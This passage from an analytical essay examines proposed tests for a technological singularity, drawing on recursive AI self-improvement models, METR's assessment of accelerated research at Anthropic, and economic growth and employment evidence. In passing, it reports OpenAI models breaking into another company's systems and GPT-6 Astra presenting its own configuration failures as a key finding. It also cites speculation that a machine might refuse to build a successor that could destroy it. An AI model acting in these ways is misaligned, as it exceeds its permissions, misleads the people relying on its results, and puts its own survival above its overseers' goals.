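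Vinge gives a much better example, the rise of human beings. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can run through the possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. This was a break from every earlier kind of change, but it took so many generations that no early human could have seen it happening.

So a discontinuity can be real even if the people living through it can't see it. This does not contradict the objection, which concludes only that passing a task test does not show that a singularity has arrived. If a singularity can look like ordinary automation, task tests are even less useful for telling the two apart. The reply does work against the stronger claim that, because daily life seems normal, no singularity can have begun.

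It also fits rather badly with Vinge's own forecast of a very fast runaway. When he wondered what would come after the singularity's arrival, he was thinking of the next month or two, or even the next day or two. People could overlook such a singularity for a short time at most.

### When research is the task

The third premise looks safest when we consider one task at a time, but automation accumulates. If a share s of working hours becomes free and everyone affected moves to the remaining work, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s):

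| Share of hours automated | Output, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The first five percentage points of automation add about 5% to output, but the five points between 90% and 95% double it. Automation at a steady, familiar pace would therefore eventually produce a very unfamiliar kind of growth. The formula assumes that at 99% the whole workforce would be useful in jobs that once occupied one person in a hundred, which is a lot to assume. Still, the result seriously challenges the idea that more automation must always bring the same kind of growth.

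The objection is much weaker if research is one of the automated tasks. Automating driving raises output once, but automating research could bring forward the next round of automation and improve the machines that do the research, which is the feedback behind Good's intelligence explosion.

Szabo also answered this argument, saying that the feedback is not new because computers have helped to design better computers since the first compilers and circuit-design programs. Such growth can look exponential for a time, he wrote, but it must flatten into an S-curve because the number of particles within reach limits computing. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could only increase that number with the cube of time. Gwern replied that the physical limit is so high that it might as well be infinite. Even if the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of it was wrong by many orders of magnitude,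 computing power could double many more times.

Gwern has the stronger argument, because a limit that far away would not prevent a break from happening first. Nearer limits are more of a problem. Szabo noted that processor speeds were already rising more slowly than they once had. Tim May, who had worked at Intel, added that the cost of a chip factory had gone from under $20 million around 1970 to more than $5 billion. Each generation of chips had to sell well enough to pay for the next, and May doubted that this would always happen.

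How far research can speed itself up is therefore an empirical question that the past can't settle. If a machine could carry out all of AI research, we could no longer safely assume the third premise, because nothing in the history of automation closely resembles that. This does little to defend the everyday tests, however, because driverless taxis and towel-folding robots don't do research.

Coding is a much more relevant case, since AI systems are themselves software. In the simplified model above, unlimited code raised output by 26% while human effort on the later stages stayed fixed. Once code is unlimited, though, doubling the capacity to review and release it doubles the amount of software. Automating those last human stages would therefore make far more difference than automating the first ones.

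## AI that improves AI

Under the proposed test closest to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, the singularity arrives when AI drives its own improvement and the pace of improvement rises as a result. Wood (2008), in *Anticipating the singularity*, noted that people often used the word for the moment when machines overtake us at designing computers, or at designing AI, which he called "not quite the same thing". Unlike the tests based on conversation, driving and housework, this one comes with a mechanism, so we can state the conditions for runaway self-improvement and look for evidence of them.

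### Four thresholds

Someone who says that AI is improving AI could mean any of these:

1. AI is a tool in AI research. People use it to clean data or find bugs, as they use other software.
2. AI writes most of the code. People still decide what to build and whether it works.
3. AI does the research without people. It picks the questions, runs the experiments, interprets the results and trains its successor.
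4. Each gain makes the next one faster.

An intelligence explosion requires each gain in AI to make the next one come faster. AI could do all the research and progress could still slow down, if discoveries got harder faster than the AI researchers got better. Progress could also speed up for years while people still ran the laboratories, if each new model made them more productive than the one before.

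Huxiu's *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, points out that an improvement also has to last. A model that thinks for longer may give a better answer, but the next user gets the same model as before. Some systems make lasting changes. One called AIDE² worked alone for eight days and found seven improvements, and another, ELITE, raised its score on a programming benchmark from 60.0% to 85.6%. Both changed only the software around the model, such as its tools and memory.

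Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that today's AI can't make itself smarter. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed once training ends. When OpenAI models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, they learned nothing from it. But Good's machine designs a better machine, which it can do without changing itself. Huxiu also describes an experiment in which a mid-sized model edited its own weights and improved for eight rounds in a row, gaining 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. Riemer and Peter's stronger point is that people still start each of these loops.

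### When a gain speeds up the next one

Whether self-improvement speeds up or runs down depends on two numbers. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given set of computers, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. A common model, which comes from the economist Charles Jones, is

dA/dt = c R^p A^(1−q).

The exponent p measures how much extra effort helps. If p were 1, twice the effort would produce twice the progress, but researchers duplicate one another's work, so p is probably lower. The exponent q measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the rate of progress by A gives the proportional growth rate, cR^p A^(−q). With q = 0.5 and constant research effort, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29%. Laboratories have kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more computers.

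Suppose AI takes over the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(p−q), and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−q). With q = 0.5, that factor is 1.07 if p = 0.6 and 0.93 if p = 0.4. So progress speeds up only if p exceeds q, in which case A grows hyperbolically. The table shows how many years the improvement would take if A's initial growth rate were one doubling a year.

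| Doublings of A | p = 0.6, q = 0.5 | p = 0.5, q = 0.5 | p = 0.4, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 20 | 43.3 |
| 40 | 13.5 | 40 | 216 |
| unlimited | 14.4 | never | never |

The two loops have very different long-run outcomes, but after five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, the loop that will explode is less than two years ahead of the one that is slowing down. Modest errors in measuring A could hide that gap.

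A feedback loop that eventually slows can still begin with a large speed-up. Suppose handing the research to AI raises research effort tenfold overnight. With p = 0.4, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast (10^0.4). Each doubling of A then slows progress by 7%, but it stays faster than before the handover until the software is 10,000 times better. Everyone in the field would notice the acceleration, even though it would not lead to an intelligence explosion.

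The feedback could also work while people still did some of the research, but with p = 0.6, q = 0.5 and a fixed number of people, each doubling of A would have to raise total research effort by 78% to keep progress from slowing. An assistant that makes its users slightly more productive with each new version falls far short of that.

### Computing power and experiments

Software can improve a great deal without better hardware. Wood cites a calculation by Geordie Rose of the computer company D-Wave that a 2007 supercomputer would take ten years to factor a 75-digit number with a 1977 algorithm, while a 1977 Apple II would take three years with a 2007 algorithm. If AI software can improve in the same way, an intelligence explosion could happen without new chip factories.

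Discovering a better AI algorithm does take hardware, though, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, work through this limit for Epoch AI. In their simplest version, research effort combines labour L and computing power K:

R = L^(1/3) K^(2/3).

The exponents come from their guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing. If AI doubles the labour while the amount of computing stays the same, R rises by only 26%. This has the same effect as dividing p by three. The loop with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 would have exploded, but now its growth slows, because each doubling of A multiplies A's growth rate by 0.81.

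That formula may still be too optimistic, since it assumes that extra researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power. If labour and computing power are poor substitutes, the shortage will limit research, just as human review limited software production when reviewers couldn't keep up with AI-written code. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two necessary conditions for an explosion. Labour must be able to replace computing power easily enough, and AI must improve faster than new ideas get harder to find. Labour replaces computing power well in the paper's baseline estimate, but poorly in an alternative estimate that accounts for the growing size of the leading models.

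Experiments also take time, and some can't start until others have finished. As Ho and Whitfill put it, even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. AI might ease the shortage of computing power by designing better chips, though factories would still have to make them. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has used AI to improve chip designs by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area.

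### Estimates of the returns

Ho and Whitfill call the ratio p/q the returns to research. A ratio above 1 means progress speeds up once AI does the research, as long as computing power is not a bottleneck. The two worked cases have ratios of 1.2 and 0.8.

They estimated it in two ways. First, they measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the overall range was wide enough to include values below 1. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas from others. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique heavily inspired by work on computer vision.

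Their other method used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. They put the continuous growth rate of software efficiency at 1.1 a year, which is roughly a tripling, against 1.3 for spending on computing and 0.85 for staff. With a weight of two-thirds on computing, this gives

p/q = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The data aren't good enough to distinguish 0.96 from 1. If computing power stops growing, the bottleneck cuts the effective returns by a factor of three, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. But companies keep buying computers, so the full correction applies best to an explosion too fast for them to buy more.

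Ho and Whitfill don't think these numbers settle much. The Jones model describes economies whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and in an intelligence explosion they would grow far faster. The model also treats better AI as more researchers rather than cleverer ones, although infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve little. Ho and Whitfill want experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. One reader doubted this approach and would rather study what stops AI from doing the actual research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data.

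Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that after AI takes over AI research, software efficiency could improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or at least a millionfold, before reaching its limits. The computing power effectively available for training has recently risen about tenfold a year, so this would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. But a reader on LessWrong pointed out that half the inputs to one of the paper's estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that people would mistake formal presentation for evidence.

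The AI Futures Project uses a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than with people alone. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next, then adjusts for the multiplier. If people needed ten years, a constant multiplier of 25 would cut this to about five months. For superintelligence, the multiplier is 2,000, and the forecast date is April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The forecasters admit that they rely substantially on intuitive judgement. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), by November 2026 they thought a superhuman AI researcher was most likely to arrive in 2027, mainly because of new evidence from inside Anthropic.

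### What the laboratories report

Few people dispute that AI is now a tool in AI research, or that it writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but it says of AI that designs and develops its own successor, "We are not there yet". When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated AI research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space. That is a bold claim, but an intern works under supervision, so it falls short of claiming that AI can develop its own successor.

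AI can write most of a company's code while people remain involved in most code changes. At Google, according to Huxiu, AI writes more than 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of code changes go through with little human interaction.

Writing eight times as much code does not mean research is eight times as fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that engineers would have written even more code if AI had made coding much faster and extra code were very valuable. It therefore considers two possibilities (METR, 2026). AI may have sped up coding only modestly, with engineers writing much more because the extra code is useful. Or it may have sped up coding at least 23-fold while extra code is worth little, so engineers spend the time they save on other bottlenecks.

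Asking employees how much AI helps them hasn't produced firm answers either. METR (2026) found that an internal survey Anthropic cited in a risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt examines a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model made the company's staff four times as productive. He takes this to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee did four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour, which he considers very unlikely.

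Controlled trials should be more reliable, but as AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find programmers who will work without it for comparison. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models from early 2025 slowed developers down, while newer ones seem to speed them up. METR (2026) explains that the newer trial probably understates the benefit, because some developers avoided taking part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

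### Inside Anthropic

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small METR team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

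| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year. These results surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

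The 80% figure is open to dispute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the pace then takes 3.5 times the labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice the labour if computing power also doubles. He concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. One could answer that AI also caused the extra purchases, but a loop that needs more computers each time can go no faster than suppliers can deliver them.

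The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR's comparison period starts just before that speedup, so the new acceleration is in addition to it.

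Even if AI caused most of the doubling, each gain may not be making the next one faster. On Ho and Whitfill's figure, software efficiency was tripling every year, which is about 1.6 doublings, so twice that pace is 3.2 doublings a year. If p exceeds q by 0.1, feedback over those 3.2 doublings would raise the pace by only about 25%. For feedback alone to double the pace, p would have to exceed q by about 0.3. A likelier explanation is that large numbers of AIs are now doing research, which raises R and speeds up progress whether or not p exceeds q. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only "if acceleration compounds", and we can't tell from one doubling of the pace whether it will.

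### Research without people

Most of METR's evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, but much of research has no clear answers. Epoch AI tested models on this kind of work by giving them its own staff's tasks and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements on average. These models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

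GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Without supervision, a system that made this mistake could carry it into every later experiment that relied on the result.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research work, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. So the index that looks best for tracking AI progress can fail to show large differences in how well models do research.

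Epoch's staff study AI but don't build frontier models, so a laboratory that does might get better results on its own work. Epoch has also already handed over the making of basic charts to AI, and dropped that task from the test because a model could usually do it in one try. Still, AI would have to choose questions and recognise important results for research to continue without people.

### Crowcroft's objection

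Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, accepts that AI is slowly taking over the work of improving AI. But he told Live Science that people have used tools to build better tools since "the flint and iron age", and that programmers have long done so with compilers and debuggers. Nick Szabo made a similar argument about compilers in 2011. The argument implies that AI improving AI is no reason to announce a singularity, since centuries of tools making better tools did not produce one.

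The reply is that people were the bottleneck each time. A better axe helped someone make the next axe, but it did not add toolmakers or produce new ideas. A compiler saves a programmer weeks of work, but the programmer still has to think of what to write next. In the model, tools like these raised R a little, but R still depended mainly on the number of people and the hours they could work. If AI does the research, R can double whenever the software does.

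I.J. Good's argument holds only if this reply is right, and I see no error in it as a description of what full automation would change. But it describes research without people, and at the end of 2026 people were still choosing most of the questions and checking most of the answers. Crowcroft's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that AI-written code proves a singularity. The objection would be much weaker if AI could run a research programme alone, though scarce computing power might then replace people as the bottleneck.

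### Private evidence and a blurred date

Few people can directly observe whether AI research is speeding up. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access, but then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. He also notes that without counting unreleased models, one could argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. An intelligence explosion could therefore have progressed some way before the public evidence showed it.

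The companies also have money at stake. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI to be a plausible cause of the speedup. Investors can read the statement as a warning of risk, but also as a claim that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

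In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks they had already crossed it. The date is hard to fix because it depends on the starting period, the benchmarks and how much of the speed-up one credits to AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that the skills that matter for AI research are becoming harder to test as they improve.

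The test can also miss the kind of singularity Vinge described. A commenter on Wood's post suggested that a machine cleverer than us might decline to build a successor that could destroy it. Superhuman intelligence would then exist, but there would be no self-improving loop to detect.

A false positive seems more likely, because a feedback loop can run for years and then fade. To rule that out, we would need to see doubling times keep shrinking while research effort from people and computers stayed roughly constant, or at least after correcting for its growth. In the case with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, software must improve about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, before the pace of improvement doubles. Even then, the next doubling might be harder than the model predicts. Von Foerster's population equation was also based on a real feedback, but it failed after about three decades.

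## Jobs and economic growth

A few companies hold most of the evidence on how fast AI research is moving, but governments publish figures on jobs and output that anyone can check. If human affairs no longer continued in their familiar form, those figures ought to change. Two proposed tests are therefore whether machines can do the jobs people do for pay and whether output suddenly starts growing much faster.

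### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, a 2005 article in AI Magazine. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress by the share of those jobs that they can do acceptably. Nilsson offered it as a test of human-level AI rather than of a singularity. He argued for general systems that could learn a job as a new employee does, rather than a separate program for every occupation.

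Unlike the Turing test, this one gives a partial score and doesn't require fooling anybody. But the score depends on the list of jobs. On a list from 1880, when nearly half of American workers were farmers, machines would have scored close to 50% by 2000 with hardly any AI.

An up-to-date list of tasks makes the test much harder to pass, because people keep inventing new work. The economist William Nordhaus describes this as a race between automating tasks and creating them. AI might master the tasks of 2016, but by then there could be a whole new list. To pass in full, machines would have to keep doing the new tasks as well. This would be excellent evidence of general human-level intelligence, but not of superhuman intelligence.

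Vernor Vinge forecast technological unemployment as one symptom of an approaching singularity. He expected a smaller and smaller elite to do the truly productive work.

### Able to do a job and doing it

Nilsson's test is about what machines could do, which employment figures don't measure directly because they reflect employers' decisions. A machine may be able to do a job for years before an employer uses it. The machine may cost more than the worker, or the law may require a licensed person. Some customers want to deal with a human, and a firm may need years to reorganise its work around the machine.

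People can keep jobs that machines do better. Suppose an AI can produce $100 of code or $30 of bookkeeping in an hour, while a person can produce $25 of code or $20 of bookkeeping. While AI time is scarce, the business does best to leave the bookkeeping to people, because it gives up $100 of code for every hour the AI spends on bookkeeping. If AI time becomes plentiful, people keep the bookkeeping only if they cost less than the AI for the same work.

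People also lose jobs that machines can't yet do. Employers may cut staff because they expect AI to improve, or blame AI for cuts they wanted anyway. In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) doubts that AI explains several large Australian layoffs. The airline Qantas cited AI when it cut 850 jobs, but it was sending the work to India, which Quiggin considers its longstanding strategy. National Australia Bank denied that AI played any part in its cuts. It has announced mass sackings in most years since 2010, but its total staff numbers have not changed.

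### AI on paid work

Researchers have tried to measure ability directly by giving AI systems work that people do for money. Two attempts from autumn 2025 produced very different scores. For *GDPval*, OpenAI took tasks from 44 occupations and asked experienced professionals to compare a model's work with an expert's, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for clients in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best AI agent matched the freelancer on 2.5% of them.

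Those scores are old. By December 2025 OpenAI's best model had reached about 71% on GDPval, and much stronger models have come out since. Comparing the two benchmarks still shows how much results depend on the unit of work. A GDPval task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and usually ended in a single document. A freelance project could involve many files in unusual formats, and one bad file could spoil the whole delivery. A job is larger still, since an employee also has to find out what needs doing.

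More recently, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The best current systems still fall short of Nilsson's test, at least for this kind of office work.

Few employers use AI as much as they could. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

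### American jobs in late 2026

The unemployment rate is nothing like what Vinge expected. It was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), although hiring had stalled.

Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports more worrying findings from a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a gap equal to about 1% of all jobs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

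These two findings are compatible. A graduate who works in a restaurant because they can't find an office job isn't counted as unemployed, and neither is someone who has given up looking for work. The unemployment rate could therefore stay low while AI closed off a large part of the labour market.

The study names AI as a possible cause, but in April 2023 GPT-4 was only a month old, and few firms can have reorganised around it. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates had risen steeply. AI may explain more of the later shortfall than the early part. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, describe the effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed.

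AI also creates jobs while companies are building it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the boom. He estimated that data centres and the rise in share prices had together lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, and that it would otherwise have been around 4.3%. Job losses from AI, if there are any, may therefore be partly offset in the unemployment rate by jobs that depend on spending on AI.

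### Hanson's growth eras

Some economists treat a jump in the growth rate as the sign of a singularity. Robin Hanson made the historical case in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), where he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three eras, each with a steady doubling time. The last row of this table continues the pattern.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
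|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

The world economy grew a few hundredfold in each era before the next one began. Hanson concluded that this "weakly suggests" a new era within the next century, in which the economy would double in days.

The figure for industry looks strange because the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson's model treats the modern economy as a mixture of farming and industry, and 6.3 years is the doubling time it would approach as industry took over. In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he used the present doubling time of about 15 years. With that figure, the jump from farming to industry is about 60-fold, and the next era would double the economy every three weeks to three months. That is still extraordinary,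 but the range shows how much the forecast depends on one number.

Each era in Hanson's curve is an ordinary exponential, so the curve never reaches infinity. The singularity would be the change from one era to the next. Only two such changes have occurred, very few to extrapolate from, and the size of the early economies is partly guesswork.

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, questions how much we can learn from even the better-documented change, the Industrial Revolution. British income per person grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. People often cite this 15-fold acceleration as evidence that a further tenfold acceleration is possible. But years with growth ten times the average were fairly common in the early period, because that meant growth of only 0.7%, while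 a year of growth at ten times today's average would be unlike almost any on record.

Clancy therefore measures the acceleration against normal year-to-year variation in growth. By that measure, a second industrial revolution would raise growth in the richest economies to about 2.8% a year. This is a good reply to the argument that a tenfold acceleration could easily happen again because it has happened before. But it doesn't show what AI can do, because the size of yearly fluctuations before 1750 has little to do with how productive a machine can be.

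### What a growth rate means

Most of the current argument is about economic growth of 10% to 30% a year, far below Hanson's figures. An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.6 times |
| 4.7% | 15.1 years | 2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 15 times |
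| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |

An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gives the most careful version of the growth test. He defines the singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year, and looks for signs that an economy is approaching that rate.

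His argument depends on whether computers can replace everything else that production needs. Divide the inputs into information capital, meaning computers and software, and labour, which stands for all the rest. Output then grows at the rate

g_Y = α(g_A + g_K) + (1 − α)g_L,

where g_A is the rate at which information capital improves, g_K the rate at which its quantity grows and g_L the growth of labour. The weight α measures how much output depends on information capital, and in a competitive market it equals capital's share of income.

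What happens to α depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs:

- Below 1, α falls toward zero as computers get cheaper. Growth sinks to the growth rate of labour, and better computers eventually make no difference.
- At exactly 1, α stays put and growth settles at a constant rate.
- Above 1, α rises toward 1. Output then consists of information capital producing more information capital, and growth keeps speeding up.

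Nordhaus simulated the third case with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. The growth rate in his equation rises exponentially, so output becomes enormous but stays finite in every year, whereas hyperbolic growth would make it infinite at a finite date.

Nobody in this simulation loses a job. Workers' share of income falls toward zero, yet by year 80 their wages are growing by 200% a year, because even a tiny share of such a large economy is a lot of money. On this account, a singularity could arrive with full employment, and anyone watching for Vinge's technological unemployment would miss it.

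Nordhaus checked American data for one sign of faster growth on the demand side and six on the supply side.

| What he measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on 89 kinds of consumer goods since 1929 | Spending shifts toward goods whose prices fall fastest | Their share fell slightly, slowing growth by about 0.1 points a year | Negative |
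| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising toward 80% | Up about half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
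| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising toward 100% | Rising slowly | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity outside information technology | Speeding up, if official figures hide the gains from computers | No broad increase | Negative |

The demand-side test could never have detected a full singularity, because even if consumers spent everything on information, total growth would rise only to the growth rate of the information sector.

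The last test addresses a complaint by Google's chief economist Hal Varian and others in Silicon Valley that official statistics miss the value of new technology. Nordhaus accepts that this is true of some products, such as mobile phones. But if computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that buy them would be producing more from the same recorded inputs, and on the whole they were not.

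Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". The revised paper, Nordhaus (2021), published in the American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics, reached the same tentative conclusion and presented the tests as a source of early warning.

The dates in the table are the weakest part. Nordhaus got the year 2100 by extending the recent trend in capital's share in a straight line, but in his own simulation the approach to the threshold is far from linear. An economy 30 years from the threshold would look much like one that would never reach it. His tests are better at showing that a singularity is not under way than at predicting when one might come.

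The 80% threshold could also be too high. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths to 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, leaving capital with about 55%. The economy would then be doubling every five years, but an observer using the 80% threshold would conclude that the singularity was still some way off.

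Nordhaus's data ended in the mid-2010s, before modern AI. Investment in data centres has since climbed sharply, which probably strengthens one of his positive results. The productivity test remains negative, or close to it. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects of AI on national productivity, and think the recent improvement comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI.

### The case for explosive growth

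In an ordinary economy, machines accumulate faster than workers do. A second computer helps an office worker less than the first, so each extra dollar of investment adds less and growth stabilizes. If AI could also do the worker's job, a firm could buy more labor along with more machines, and returns on investment would not have to diminish.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) build on this, arguing that AI that can broadly replace human labour could speed up growth about tenfold, because companies could expand an AI workforce very quickly and much of the automation would happen in a short period. They consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out this acceleration. That is a modest claim, since some of the objections could still be right.

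Even full automation doesn't guarantee fast growth. If machines produce everything, including more machines, output grows at

g = s(Y/K) − δ,

where s is the share of output that people invest, Y/K is the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. With s at 30% and δ at 10%, growth of 30% requires a dollar of machines to produce $1.33 a year. A dollar of capital in a rich country now produces roughly a third of that dollar a year, with people helping. At that rate, the fully automated economy would not grow at all. Explosive growth therefore needs AI workers that are cheap as well as capable, and how cheap they become depends on continued progress in chips, robots and energy.

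In Epoch AI's simulation of the whole economy, which includes falling costs and reinvestment, growth could pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and 30% a year with 50% to 70% automated. In the simpler calculation used earlier for automating 5% of working hours, automating 30% of them produces a one-time 43% rise in output. Simulations like Epoch AI's produce much more growth because machines free up people's time and can also do the automated tasks in far larger quantities than people did.

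### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

AI executives commonly predict double-digit growth. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has mentioned 10% to 15% a year. The economists Ben Moll, of the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, responded in September 2026 with *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and they agree that standard theory allows explosive growth. But they think explosive growth is very unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and that 4% to 5% would be a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that growth in American output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

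They say five things would all have to be true:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on whatever has been automated.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, so technology itself improves explosively.

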